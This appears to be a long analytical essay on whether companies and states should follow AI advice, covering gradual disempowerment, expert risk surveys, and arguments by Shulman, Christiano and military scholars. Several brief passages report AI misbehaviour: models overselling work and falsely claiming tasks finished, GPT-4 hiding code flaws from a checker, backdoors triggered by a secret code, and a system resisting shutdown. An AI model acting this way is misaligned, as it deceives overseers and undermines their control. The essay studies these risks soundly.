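In their account, competitors outpace people who refuse to let AI guide their decisions, and market pressure then leaves those people little choice but to go along. People who attempt oversight find that business now moves faster than anyone can follow. Companies replace human managers with AI because keeping them would put the companies at an immediate disadvantage, even though nobody set out to give up authority.

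Dependence on AI then reinforces itself, because once AI systems set the pace of competition, a company needs more of them to keep up. Companies first use the systems for emails and administrative work, then to run projects and whole departments, and eventually to run supply chains too large for any person to manage. As the economy becomes more complex, people hand over more of the critical decisions.

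Finally, nobody can remove AI from essential services and markets without risking their collapse, because people have lost the skills to take charge again and depend on AI for their livelihoods. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to shutting down a power grid, which would do a country immense harm. An army can't safely give up AI either, because it would be far weaker than one that kept it.

People can depend on a system without losing control to it. Britain can't do without its power grid, but people still decide what British factories make. People lose control through dependence only if the system also makes the decisions and those who are supposed to oversee it can no longer change them. Hendrycks and colleagues assert that this will happen, but their passage contains no data on it. Experiments are needed to measure how well people keep their skills and their ability to check the system's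 decisions.

The payoffs from the earlier game can at least show how the three stages would fit together. In the version with partial adherence and proportional costs, following another 10% of recommendations raises a company's payoff by 1 and lowers its rival's by 2, so each is 1 worse off when both do it. After ten such steps, both companies follow every recommendation and each has a payoff of 40 instead of 50, though neither faced a single decision to give up 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect humans to lose control through small decisions that each save some time or money.

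Entanglement then makes stopping worse than continuing, even if both companies stop. At first, two followers who agreed to stop would each go from 40 to 50. Suppose that after some years neither company employs anyone who can plan routes or set prices, so a company that stops following now has 15 less than it would have had at the start. If both stop, each has 35 instead of the 40 it gets by continuing, so they have no reason to agree to stop, even if someone can enforce the agreement. This happens whenever the loss from going back is more than *c* − *g*, the amount by which two followers are worse off than two holdouts, which is 10 here.

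Whether the companies are permanently stuck depends on how long the cost of going back lasts. Hiring and training planners is mostly a one-off expense. If going back cost each company 60 points once and left it 10 points better off every year afterwards, it would pay for itself in six years. Entanglement is irreversible only if going back would cause harm that a society couldn't withstand even once, such as a breakdown in its food or electricity supply.

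The view therefore requires *E* to be large, and probably growing. As in any prisoner's dilemma, *c* has to be more than *g*, but it also has to look smaller than *g* + *E* each time a group decides whether to follow AI advice a little more. If *c* climbed quickly and visibly, even ruthless competitors would stop following the advice. The view is most plausible when *c* arrives late or is hard to see, so that it seems bearable until going back has become too difficult.

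Between hostile states, *E* may be large enough to outweigh almost any drawback. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. By contrast, when scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues are discussing handing AI research over to AI, which is riskier than following its advice on strategy or supplies, but the same reasoning applies.

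Even so, the three recommend that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and integrate AI carefully into military command, while keeping meaningful human control. Their own argument implies that states will do the first two but struggle to keep that control.

### Would an aligned adviser warn its users?

One might expect aligned AI systems, meaning those that try to do what the people they serve want, to point out the trap. Northway's system could tell the directors that their planners are forgetting how to plan and that in five years they won't be able to run the company without it.

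Such a warning would be valuable if the directors had underestimated the cost. In the earlier example, where two boards believed *c* was 15 when it was 30, an honest adviser would have saved both companies from a mistake. But a warning doesn't change what each company gains by acting alone. Suppose *c* really is 15, everyone knows it, and Northway's directors ask whether to follow their adviser now that Calder follows its own. Northway gets 40 by following and 30 by holding out. An adviser that serves Northway has to recommend following, although it can truthfully add that both companies would be better off if neither did. Calder's system gives its directors the same advice for the same reason.

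Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a whole society's institutions could gradually stop serving human interests even while each AI system does what its users specified, so aligning individual systems would not be enough. Under Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, humans with aligned AI can match any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence. This does not remove the problem, because the competition here is between groups of humans.

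Still, advisers could help the companies coordinate as well as warn them. In the assurance game, each company is content to hold out as long as it expects the other to, so a trustworthy forecast of the rival's behaviour might be all they need. The two systems might also find a bargain that the directors had overlooked, or a way for each company to verify what the other is doing. Kulveit and colleagues list several such tools among their possible remedies, including AI delegates that represent people's interests and better methods of forecasting and collective bargaining. Aligned advisers might therefore help Northway and Calder negotiate a way out of a prisoner's dilemma, though alignment alone would not be enough.

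### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues worry that everyone, not only a group's leaders, could lose control to AI. They call this process gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over society through many small handovers to AI, without a sudden takeover.

The argument starts from the premise that people influence institutions both deliberately, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and because institutions need them. Companies mostly depend on people to make things and to buy them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which is partly why they built schools and extended political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and those people can refuse orders.

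If AI does most of this work, institutions no longer have to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content to function. People also become less able to influence institutions deliberately. A strike achieves little if the employer can run the business without the strikers, and a government with automated police has less to fear from a protest.

Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states" as a partial precedent. These states live largely on income such as oil revenue, so they depend less on taxing their citizens. They can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and their citizens tend to be less involved in politics. The precedent is suggestive, but Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained one. Norway still taxes and employs its people, though, so its case doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that no longer needed them.

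Competition pushes institutions to rely on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI more authority, perhaps until they can no longer compete. AI systems can work without rest, and a company can copy them as soon as it has the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Companies that employ people must also pay payroll taxes and obey wage and safety laws, few of which have an equivalent for AI.

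Expectations about AI can also hurt a holdout before it loses any contracts to its rival. If people think that AI will soon do a job, fewer of them will train for it and fewer companies will pay for the training. If nobody studies freight planning because everyone expects software to do it, Calder will struggle to hire planners however much it values human judgement. In the payoff table, two holdouts would then each get less than 50, because holding out has become less productive.

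States face similar pressure, because those that rely on humans for defence, economic development and regulation may lose ground to those that give more power to AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes and colleagues (2024) on how competition between states has shaped their internal structure. They argue that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory", even if it makes people's lives worse.

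The outcome could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich and may become richer, but a shrinking share of the economy serves their wishes. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Someone could accept that competition will produce the first but doubt that it will produce the second.

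### Could owners and voters still change course?

Northway's shareholders still own the company, so in principle they could order its directors to start checking the AI's advice again. But shareholders who can't judge the company's decisions will judge its returns, which look best while it follows the advice. If they insist on more human oversight, their company will be slower than its competitors. Ownership protects their income, but it doesn't necessarily give them a reason to intervene or the knowledge to do so.

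Kulveit and colleagues also cite an argument by Beren Millidge (2025) that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid technological growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. But the entrepreneurs were owners too, so the example shows that people who own the wrong assets can lose their influence. It is less clear that the owners of AI companies would lose theirs.

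Voters could elect a government that required human oversight of important decisions, taxed AI revenue and used the money to pay for human work. Kulveit and colleagues discuss such measures and expect most of them to be stopgaps. The more a rule reduces profits, the greater the incentive to evade it. If only one country adopts strict rules, it may fall behind, and the most powerful economies could then be those whose people have the least influence. Politicians might also ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, which would reduce the effect of elections on policy.

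In this account, redistribution would solve an economic problem but take away some of the leverage voters had over the state. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people become dependent on the government, while the government no longer depends on their taxes.

Competition puts less pressure on countries than this view suggests. Rich countries have kept weekends, pensions and workplace safety rules for generations, although some of their trading partners provide much less. A country that grows at 3% a year while its neighbour grows at 5% becomes relatively poorer, but it doesn't go out of business as a freight company might. Selection between countries is slow unless they go to war. A supporter of the view could answer that governments adopted these protections while they needed workers and soldiers, as every state so far has, so history can't show what they would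 do without that need.

Both sides should be able to agree that the chance to change course is better early. While people still have jobs as well as votes, they can withhold something that institutions need. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that leverage shrinks with each handover to AI, even if the economy is booming.

### How seriously experts take the danger

In a survey from late 2025, 272 AI experts in 37 countries judged 24 risks from AI. The survey, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

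One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". The definition covered people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. It also included the possibility that people would feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life or become "cognitively enfeebled". Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one.

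For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, then assuming that they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures against the risks. Examples of catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a global collapse of democracy.

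With pragmatic measures in place, the average estimate for the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 5% for each of the 24 risks and stayed above 10% for only five. Loss of human agency was not one of those five, so its estimate was between 5 and 10%. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, 18 of the risks had an estimated chance of at least 10%, and loss of human agency was again not among the five most severe.

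The experts were more worried about competition itself. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, was one of three risks that tied for the highest severity. The experts estimated its chance of causing a catastrophe at 16.6%, falling to 7% with pragmatic measures. For the concentration of power and resources through AI, the estimate fell less, from 18% to 11%. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's summary of the study, suggests that safeguards on AI models may do little about problems that come from competition between companies or countries.

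Some panellists gave reasons similar to those of Kulveit and colleagues. One expected that over the next five years people would neglect the loss of human agency, even though those years might be the best opportunity to avoid the worst outcomes. Another put the chance of catastrophe from this loss at 10%, or 5% with pragmatic measures, because cheap controls seldom deal with gradual disempowerment.

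The survey tests the view only roughly, however. It had no question about whether competition forces groups to follow AI advice. Its definition of lost agency ranges from a person feeling powerless to a society giving up important decisions, so two experts could give the same number with different outcomes in mind. Five years is also a short time for a process that is supposed to be gradual. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may suit security threats better than slow social change. Losses of $100 billion would be enormous, but far less severe than humanity losing control of its institutions.

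The panel may also have been more worried than most people who know about AI. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risks are likely to take those risks seriously, and they rated the risks they had chosen to work on. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% for AI catastrophes by 2030, although they used a far higher threshold for catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

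An average can also hide wide disagreement. If nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and one puts it at 60%, the average is 6.9%, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. Some individual estimates from outside the panel are higher. Critch wrote in 2024 that he saw a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040.

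## The view that good AI advice should be followed and refusing it is the danger

If Northway and Calder gain more from following the advice than they lose in control and skill, they have no dilemma. Both should follow it, and a company that refuses only harms itself. Some researchers expect AI advice to become this good on questions far more important than freight, such as how to prevent wars and pandemics. They worry that people will reject good advice, or won't be able to tell it from bad.

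Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, raises a similar worry about individuals in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggests that the people who are worst at making decisions might opt out of the technologies that would help them, and so fall further behind. Carl Shulman, a co-author of the race model described earlier, applied the idea to governments in a 2024 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

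### How advice could have changed the COVID-19 pandemic

Shulman goes through the COVID-19 pandemic stage by stage and asks what people would have done if they had AI advisers they trusted. He starts years before the outbreak, when specialists already knew that another pandemic was likely and that a coronavirus might cause it. He puts the damage at more than $10 trillion. If a pandemic on that scale has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, and it would be worth spending up to that much annually to prevent it. Shulman thinks hundreds of billions of dollars, spent on the most promising measures, would probably have prevented the COVID-19 pandemic.

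When the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan, local officials may have played down the danger because a panic could have hurt their careers. An AI adviser could have warned China's leaders how badly an uncontrolled outbreak would harm the country and the party. Local officials could have consulted one too, and would have had less to fear from reporting the outbreak if they could show they had followed sound advice.

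In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped others from testing for the virus while it developed its own test, which was faulty and late. Shulman imagines an adviser that tells the president how the delay will affect his chances of re-election and urges him to overrule the agency.

He also thinks that Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for vaccine production before trials had finished, should have spent at least ten times as much. He estimates that European governments that haggled over prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. Politicians hesitated partly because people would blame them for buying a vaccine that failed, but not for getting a good one three months later than necessary. If everyone could see what a trusted adviser recommended, politicians would risk more by ignoring the advice than by following it.

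The adviser could also have pointed out each avoidable delay, such as regulators going home for the weekend when they could have decided three days earlier. It might have recommended challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to find out sooner whether a vaccine works.

This is a thought experiment, and it benefits from hindsight. An adviser in January 2020 would have had to distinguish this outbreak from others that died out. At several stages, governments ignored people who were already giving the right advice. That supports Shulman's view that refusing good advice is dangerous, but it means that better advice would have changed little unless leaders had been more willing to listen to an AI system than to their own experts.

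### Why leaders and voters might listen

Shulman expects leaders to follow AI advice because they can use systems their own allies have built, or at least checked. They also have a strong reason to use them, since they can lose their jobs over bad results. And they don't have to persuade the public first. A president who wanted vaccines sooner but had too few trusted experts to supervise the work could have used AI instead.

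A small minority of voters who follow AI advice might be enough to make politicians compete by governing well. Suppose 95% of voters ignore AI advice and split 49 to 46 between two parties. If the other 5% ask an adviser which party will leave them better off in four years and vote on its answer, they can put either party in power. An adviser could also help these voters judge a government on how it responded to a hurricane, without blaming it for the hurricane itself.

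Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, suggested that sceptics would find this naive, because even a brilliant adviser might be unable to answer some political questions without running experiments. Shulman replied that some people already forecast political events better than others, so there is knowledge to be found. For example, the people who best understood vaccines were more likely to believe that new ones could arrive faster than ever before. He said that AI will put vastly more effort into finding such knowledge.

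Wiblin also points out that politics is about power, so an opposition party could ask its own adviser how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman accepts that parties can gain from causing failures, but says this depends on voters blaming the wrong people, a mistake that honest advisers would make less common. His reply assumes that voters have good advisers too. If only leaders have them, the best advice on how to win an election might be to deceive people.

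### Societies that suppress unwelcome advice

Shulman's best guess is that AI will greatly improve people's understanding of the world, but he worries that some societies will suppress advice they find uncomfortable. Many people prefer news that flatters their own side, though few would buy a service that openly offered to lie to them. Someone who saw honest AI weakening people's faith or political loyalty might ask an AI system to protect them from doubt. AI also makes propaganda easier to produce. Very few scientists will argue that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, but AI could produce any number of polished arguments for it.

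He is more worried about governments that impose such systems on everyone. If Iran's ruling clerics saw that some AI systems weakened people's faith and others strengthened it, they might require everyone, including themselves, to use the second kind. Officials would compete to appear more loyal, and the ideology could become more extreme. Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet Union while believing that much of its system was terrible. A regime that used AI to maximise its officials' loyalty might never produce such a leader.

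Shulman offers only partial remedies. Companies could refuse to supply oppressive governments with models that do this, but those governments could still use powerful models that anyone can download. Researchers could also warn rulers that they might end up deluding themselves.

People in a society like this might act on everything their advisers recommended and still make worse decisions than a holdout, so Shulman's case for following depends on the advice being honest.

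### How people could check that advice is honest

People need ways to check whether an AI's advice is honest, either themselves or through someone they trust. If a government asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, and the answer suits OpenAI, the government has good reason to be suspicious.

One of Shulman's solutions is for rival groups to build or audit their own systems. If people on the left and right each train an AI system to make accurate predictions, and both systems give the same answer, voters have some reason to believe it even if they don't understand the technology. He compares this to the agreement among scientists of many religions about when dinosaurs lived. Agreement between the AI systems would be less convincing if they had learned from the same data, because they might have learned the same mistakes.

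Another test is an adviser's record of predicting events after its training data ends. Such a record is much easier to build for common events than for rare ones. What happens to a million workers next year provides many nearly independent tests, but the 2008 recession happened only once. A system trained on the fact that the recession happened will also give better answers about unemployment that year, so those answers no longer test its foresight. An adviser could therefore have an excellent record on small decisions and almost none on the large ones where trust matters most.

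A developer could also train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret code, and nobody can yet reliably rule this out. Shulman suggests that people could still learn from a powerful system they don't trust by having a weaker system they do trust cross-examine it, because checking an argument is often easier than finding one. He describes an early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to hide flaws in computer code. The researchers tested ways to get correct code without letting the flaws through, and had partial success.

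Verification is hardest when one country or company is far ahead. Its rival can't build a comparable system to check the advice, and the leader may not want to hand over its own, because that would give away much of its bargaining power.

Current systems don't reliably meet Shulman's condition, according to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. It reports that they often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Those are often the tasks that users find hardest to check. The evidence is one researcher's experience, not a controlled test.

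### Matching an unaligned AI's strategy

Paul Christiano's 2019 strategy-stealing assumption offers another reason to follow good advice. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. If the humans split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and equally good at gaining influence, there is no reason to expect the AI to do better than any one group. Together, the humans can expect to keep 99% of the influence over the long-term future. Christiano means flexible influence, which people can acquire now and decide how to use later.

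The word "stealing" comes from a game theory argument that, in some symmetrical games, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could use it too. Likewise, the human groups don't have to observe or copy the AI's plan if their own aligned systems can find one that is just as good.

But the groups also have to act on the plan. Suppose the unaligned AI's resources grow at 5% a year, while the humans reject much of their own systems' advice and grow at 3%. The AI would take about 240 years to overtake them. If its resources grew at 20% a year, it would take about 30. Even a very large majority can therefore lose its lead by rejecting this advice, but it may have plenty of time to change its mind.

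Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers alignment the most important. If people can build clever AI systems but can't align them, they can't use those systems to gain influence for themselves, and Calder would be right to hold out. An AI system whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips, for example, is useful only to someone who wants paperclips.

Persuasion could also give some groups an advantage that others can't copy. If an aligned AI system does whatever its user wants, a rival can change what it does by changing the user's mind. People could avoid this by talking to others only in tightly controlled conditions, but many would find that too restrictive. It may also be easier to persuade people to adopt a simple goal, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than subtler values. Followers are presumably more vulnerable to such persuasion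 than holdouts, because they are used to acting on arguments they can't check.

Reckless groups have a different advantage, because they can take profitable risks that cautious groups won't. Christiano is less worried about this, since he thinks it is much easier to cause human extinction deliberately than by accident. Recklessness could still matter in competition between companies, where one that follows AI advice might win contracts for years by taking advice that occasionally bankrupts a firm.

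People also care about things other than influence. If the humans spend only a tenth of their resources on influencing the future and the unaligned AI spends everything, the AI accounts for about 9% of the spending on influence rather than 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might partly reverse by taxing savings. Calder's directors make a similar choice if they keep their oldest customer out of loyalty. They may lose money, but it isn't a mistake if they value the relationship more.

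Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to be a useful guide. Some readers thought his own list showed it to be mostly false. However, he doesn't expect a large coalition to rely on matching a dangerous minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from carrying it out. The coalition would have to notice the danger in time and agree on a response, which might be impossible if a hidden group strikes first.

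### Advice that nobody can understand

In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or reject it because they don't understand it. But if they always reject such advice, they permanently give up a large range of things AI could do for them.

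Northway's directors faced the same choice when the system's advice was to drop their largest customer. Approving advice and waiting for the results is reasonable if the results come quickly and the group can survive a failure. It is much less reasonable for a government deciding how to respond to a military threat, because the government may not survive a bad decision.

Competition makes it harder to refuse AI advice. Christiano says that if everyone's property were completely secure, cautious people could stay on their own land and take their time. In practice, those who develop technology faster get a larger share of the world's resources, many of which are still unclaimed. He guesses that without competition the problem might be about a third as large. It wouldn't disappear, because people also want to be richer next year. In the earlier model, a group with no rivals might still accept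 advice it doesn't understand for its own gain, *g*.

People might use other AI systems to judge the advice instead of blindly approving it or refusing it. Christiano has proposed a training method called iterative amplification, in which a person oversees an AI system with the help of several copies of it. The assistants improve as the system does, which is meant to keep the person and the assistants together smarter than the system they are training, although by the end the person has very little to do.

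Such assistants could explain a plan until Northway's directors understood it, or they could just report that it had passed a series of tests. The report would give the directors more reason to approve the plan, but they would have to trust the assistants and still wouldn't know why the plan should work.

### Should an adviser respect its users' mistakes?

Christiano wants AI systems to be corrigible, which roughly means that people can correct them and remain in control. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected that human mistakes could make aligned systems uncompetitive. People misjudge which resources will matter and how to get them. Wei Dai argued that a system that acts on those mistakes will lose to one that plans for itself, especially if the other system exploits the mistakes.

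He gave the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The person may know that the opponent is gaining better positions but have no idea how to respond. Their only hope is to let their own AI choose every move with the sole aim of winning, even if they would have preferred to play differently.

Christiano replied that a system should serve its user's preferences on reflection, which are roughly what the user would want after thinking carefully with good information. He didn't mean that it should obey instructions such as "start a car company" just because the user had heard that car companies were profitable. The user's preferences on reflection might include making money while keeping control of the company and its profits. If a rival is gathering more useful resources, the user would want the system to gather them too. A system that understood this wouldn't be held back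 by its user's bad ideas about how to compete.

This makes the adviser more competitive, but in practice the AI system would have to work out what the user would want on reflection. Wei Dai pointed out that a system might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its user would want it to keep running, and then resist an attempt to switch it off. Christiano answered that it might be safer to make systems accept correction in every case, even if their users wouldn't want that on reflection. He also agreed that the system still has to be trying to do the right thing, and thought the main risk to the approach was that the system wouldn't be. They didn't settle the disagreement.

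Suppose Northway's directors tell their system not to drop the customer, and it predicts that they would change their minds after a month's thought. Northway may lose money if the system obeys. If it drops the customer anyway, it may be serving the directors well, but it takes the decision away from them. If it argues its case and then accepts their answer, the directors stay in charge, but Northway gives up some competitiveness.

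Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) proposes that humans hand most decisions to AI systems but keep the final say about values. The AI systems would do nearly all the work of managing the risks from AI, including designing safer successors, while humans would keep control over long-term questions such as how to govern the Earth. The paper predicts that avoiding deference to AI will become increasingly uncompetitive and eventually infeasible.

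These systems would need good judgement even where nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was right. They would also have to pursue people's interests on tasks that people can't check, without secretly working towards goals of their own. Redwood Research favours handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because it expects more capable ones to be harder to align. It tentatively estimates that if the first systems are good enough, they have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over rivals. But it says that handing over in a rush poses huge risks and that more time would be much better.

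### What the view assumes about gain, edge and cost

Shulman's argument mainly requires a large *g*. A country that prevents a pandemic saves its own people without taking anything from its rivals, and probably helps them too. The competitive edge, *E*, matters more to Christiano, who expects slower groups to end up with a smaller share of the world's resources. In both arguments, everyone benefits only if the loss from following, *c*, is less than *g*, which depends largely on whether the advice is honest and the adviser aligned.

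For example, suppose *g* and *E* are both 20, and following an honest adviser costs 5. If both companies refuse, each still gets 50. If both follow, each gets 50 + 20 − 5 = 65, which is 15 more. If only one follows, it gets 85 and the holdout gets 30.

Now suppose there is a chance, *p*, that the adviser has a hidden flaw that would cost each follower another 60. The expected cost of following is then 5 + 60*p*. Two followers do better on average than two holdouts as long as *p* is below 25%, but following remains each company's best response until *p* reaches about 58%. Between those two figures, the companies are back in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better on average by following, even though both would do better if neither did.

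At *p* = 40%, two followers can expect 41 each. If the adviser then passes an audit that lowers *p* to 10%, they can expect 59 each, even though its recommendations have not changed.

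## The view that human judgement remains the advantage

An audit can show that an adviser is honest, but not that it has enough knowledge of the decision at hand or pursues the goals its users would choose. Some researchers, many of whom study armies, expect these gaps to last. They think a group that follows machine advice without question will lose to one that uses it selectively, so neither Northway nor Calder has the right policy.

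Following advice selectively is better than following all of it only if people are good at choosing which advice to reject. Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 gain a company 1 unit each and ten lose it 5 units each. A company that follows them all ends 40 units ahead. If its managers catch eight of the ten bad recommendations and wrongly reject ten good ones, it ends 70 ahead. If they reject 18 at random, it can expect to end about 33 ahead, which is worse than rejecting none.

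As with checking bids, the benefit shrinks as the adviser improves. If only two recommendations in 100 are bad, following all of them yields 88, while managers who make mistakes at the same rate as before end with about 85, because they now lose more by rejecting good advice than they gain by catching bad advice.

### Prediction and judgement

The case for human judgement draws on economics. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb, a marketing professor who writes about the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argue that by making prediction easier, AI makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Prediction here means filling in missing information, so it includes recognising a face or translating a sentence as well as forecasting next month's demand. Judgement means deciding what each possible outcome is worth.

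Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives the example of a weather forecast, which shows the chance of rain but not whether to carry an umbrella. That decision also depends on how much you mind getting wet, which a better forecast wouldn't show. Suppose the chance of rain is 30% and the nuisance of carrying an umbrella counts as 2. Someone who values staying dry at 10 should take the umbrella, because 30% of 10 is 3, but someone who values it at 5 should leave it at home, because 30% of 5 is only 1.5.

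In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay compare prediction and judgement to bread and butter. When bread gets cheaper, people want more butter, and when predictions get cheaper, organisations need to make more decisions about what to do with them. Sometimes people can make those decisions in advance. If a diagnosis always calls for the same treatment, one rule can cover every patient and a machine can apply it. Treatment for diabetes or depression varies much more between patients, so a doctor has to decide each time.

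Their essay sorts military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgement is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (choosing targets) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

Northway's routes belong in the top left. The decision whether to drop its largest customer is closer to the bottom right, because the company will make it only once and the right answer depends on what the directors want the company to be.

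The distinction between prediction and judgement is less clear when an adviser recommends actions. A system that tells Northway to drop a customer has assumed something about the directors' goals. If it can infer those goals from what they have said and done, it can predict their judgement too. Christiano's idea of serving a user's preferences on reflection depends on systems being able to do this. Such inference works best for one person with settled aims. A cabinet that disagrees about the purpose of a war has no settled aim for a system to infer, so somebody still has to choose one.

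### Why war suits machines less than commerce does

Lindsay argues that commercial AI owes much of its success to the institutions around it. A ride-hailing company has standardised maps, records of many earlier trips and courts that enforce its contracts. Wars, by contrast, are rare, each differs from the last, and the enemy lies. Lindsay adds that the outbreak of a war is evidence that someone has misjudged the situation, since the two sides would otherwise have made a deal to avoid the losses of war.

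He goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks suited to machine learning, including clear goals, large sets of past examples and a situation that doesn't change quickly. He thinks war meets only one of the eight fairly easily, which is tolerance for error. If AI speeds up war, as many people expect, it will also make the situation change faster, which is one of the things that make AI unreliable.

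The computer scientist David Parnas made a similar case in the 1980s about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. He resigned from a panel advising the project and argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before it was needed, and that the enemy could change its weapons on the day of battle. Military software normally becomes reliable because people repair it in the field, and the US Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter to do so. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

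Most of these difficulties affect generals too, since they have few wars to learn from and face enemies who try to deceive them. Lindsay gives good reasons to expect AI to do worse in war than in commerce, but these don't show that it will do worse than a human commander. To argue that, he relies on people having common sense and broad background knowledge that machines lack, and this part of his argument weakens as machines improve.

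Lindsay's argument also supports following AI advice in much of ordinary business. Freight companies, for example, have plentiful records and deal with the same customers every week. Even within armies, he thinks the most promising uses are in supply and administration, which most resemble peacetime work.

### Exploiting a predictable follower

A rival can also deliberately make AI advice fail. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will change the problem by using tactics the system has never seen, pursuing unexpected aims or corrupting the system's data. Lindsay suggests that an enemy facing automated forces might avoid them and attack civilians, move the war to regions without robots, or drag it out.

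A group that follows AI advice is especially exposed if a rival can find out what that advice will be. Suppose Northway has two customers, worth 12 and 8 a year, and can afford to secure only one of them with a discount. Its rival, Calder, can bid for only one and wins it if Northway has left it unprotected. The AI recommends protecting the larger customer, and Northway always follows its advice. Calder asks the same system the same question, gets the same answer and bids for the smaller customer, so Northway loses 8 a year.

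Northway would lose less if it were unpredictable. If it protects the larger customer 60% of the time and the smaller one 40% of the time, Calder wins an average of 4.8 whichever it bids for (40% of 12 or 60% of 8). Northway therefore loses an average of 3.2 more by being predictable.

But a good adviser could itself recommend that 60:40 mix and make each choice at random. Even with an identical copy of the system, Calder would then not know which customer to bid for. Human directors can be predictable too. Anyone who knows Calder, for example, knows that it won't give up its customer of twenty years.

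Randomising doesn't help if Calder can feed the system false information, for example by requesting sham quotes that make a declining route look busy. Someone then has to notice that the data are no longer accurate. Goldfarb and Lindsay want even junior soldiers to be able to see a system's predictions and assess whether the data behind them are reliable.

Whether predictability hurts depends on the contest. In a game of chicken, a company that can't overrule its system gains from being predictable, because its rival gives way. The company loses when its rival profits from going where the company is not, as in the contest for the two customers or a surprise attack. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue from each side's incentives and report no experiment in which a rival exploits a follower, so the size of this effect is a guess.

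Groups that rely on human judgement are vulnerable in other ways. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to attack that judgement with disinformation and subversion, and to stir up moral controversy. They also warn that an army can second-guess itself or fail to act when more people have a say in each decision. An enemy could exploit this hesitation as easily as it could exploit a group's willingness to follow AI advice.

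### Advice that supports commanders and advice that replaces them

Several recent military writers worry more about how relying on AI advice affects officers than about the quality of the advice. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, thinks AI's value lies in giving human decision-makers better tools. She considers the chief danger to be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Having a human in the loop doesn't remove that danger. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes how a system that selects the options can also narrow a commander's choice before human review begins.

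Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 wargame at the US Army War College in which one team could consult Donovan, a planning system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took half an hour to realise this. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the delay nearly made the team lose the game.

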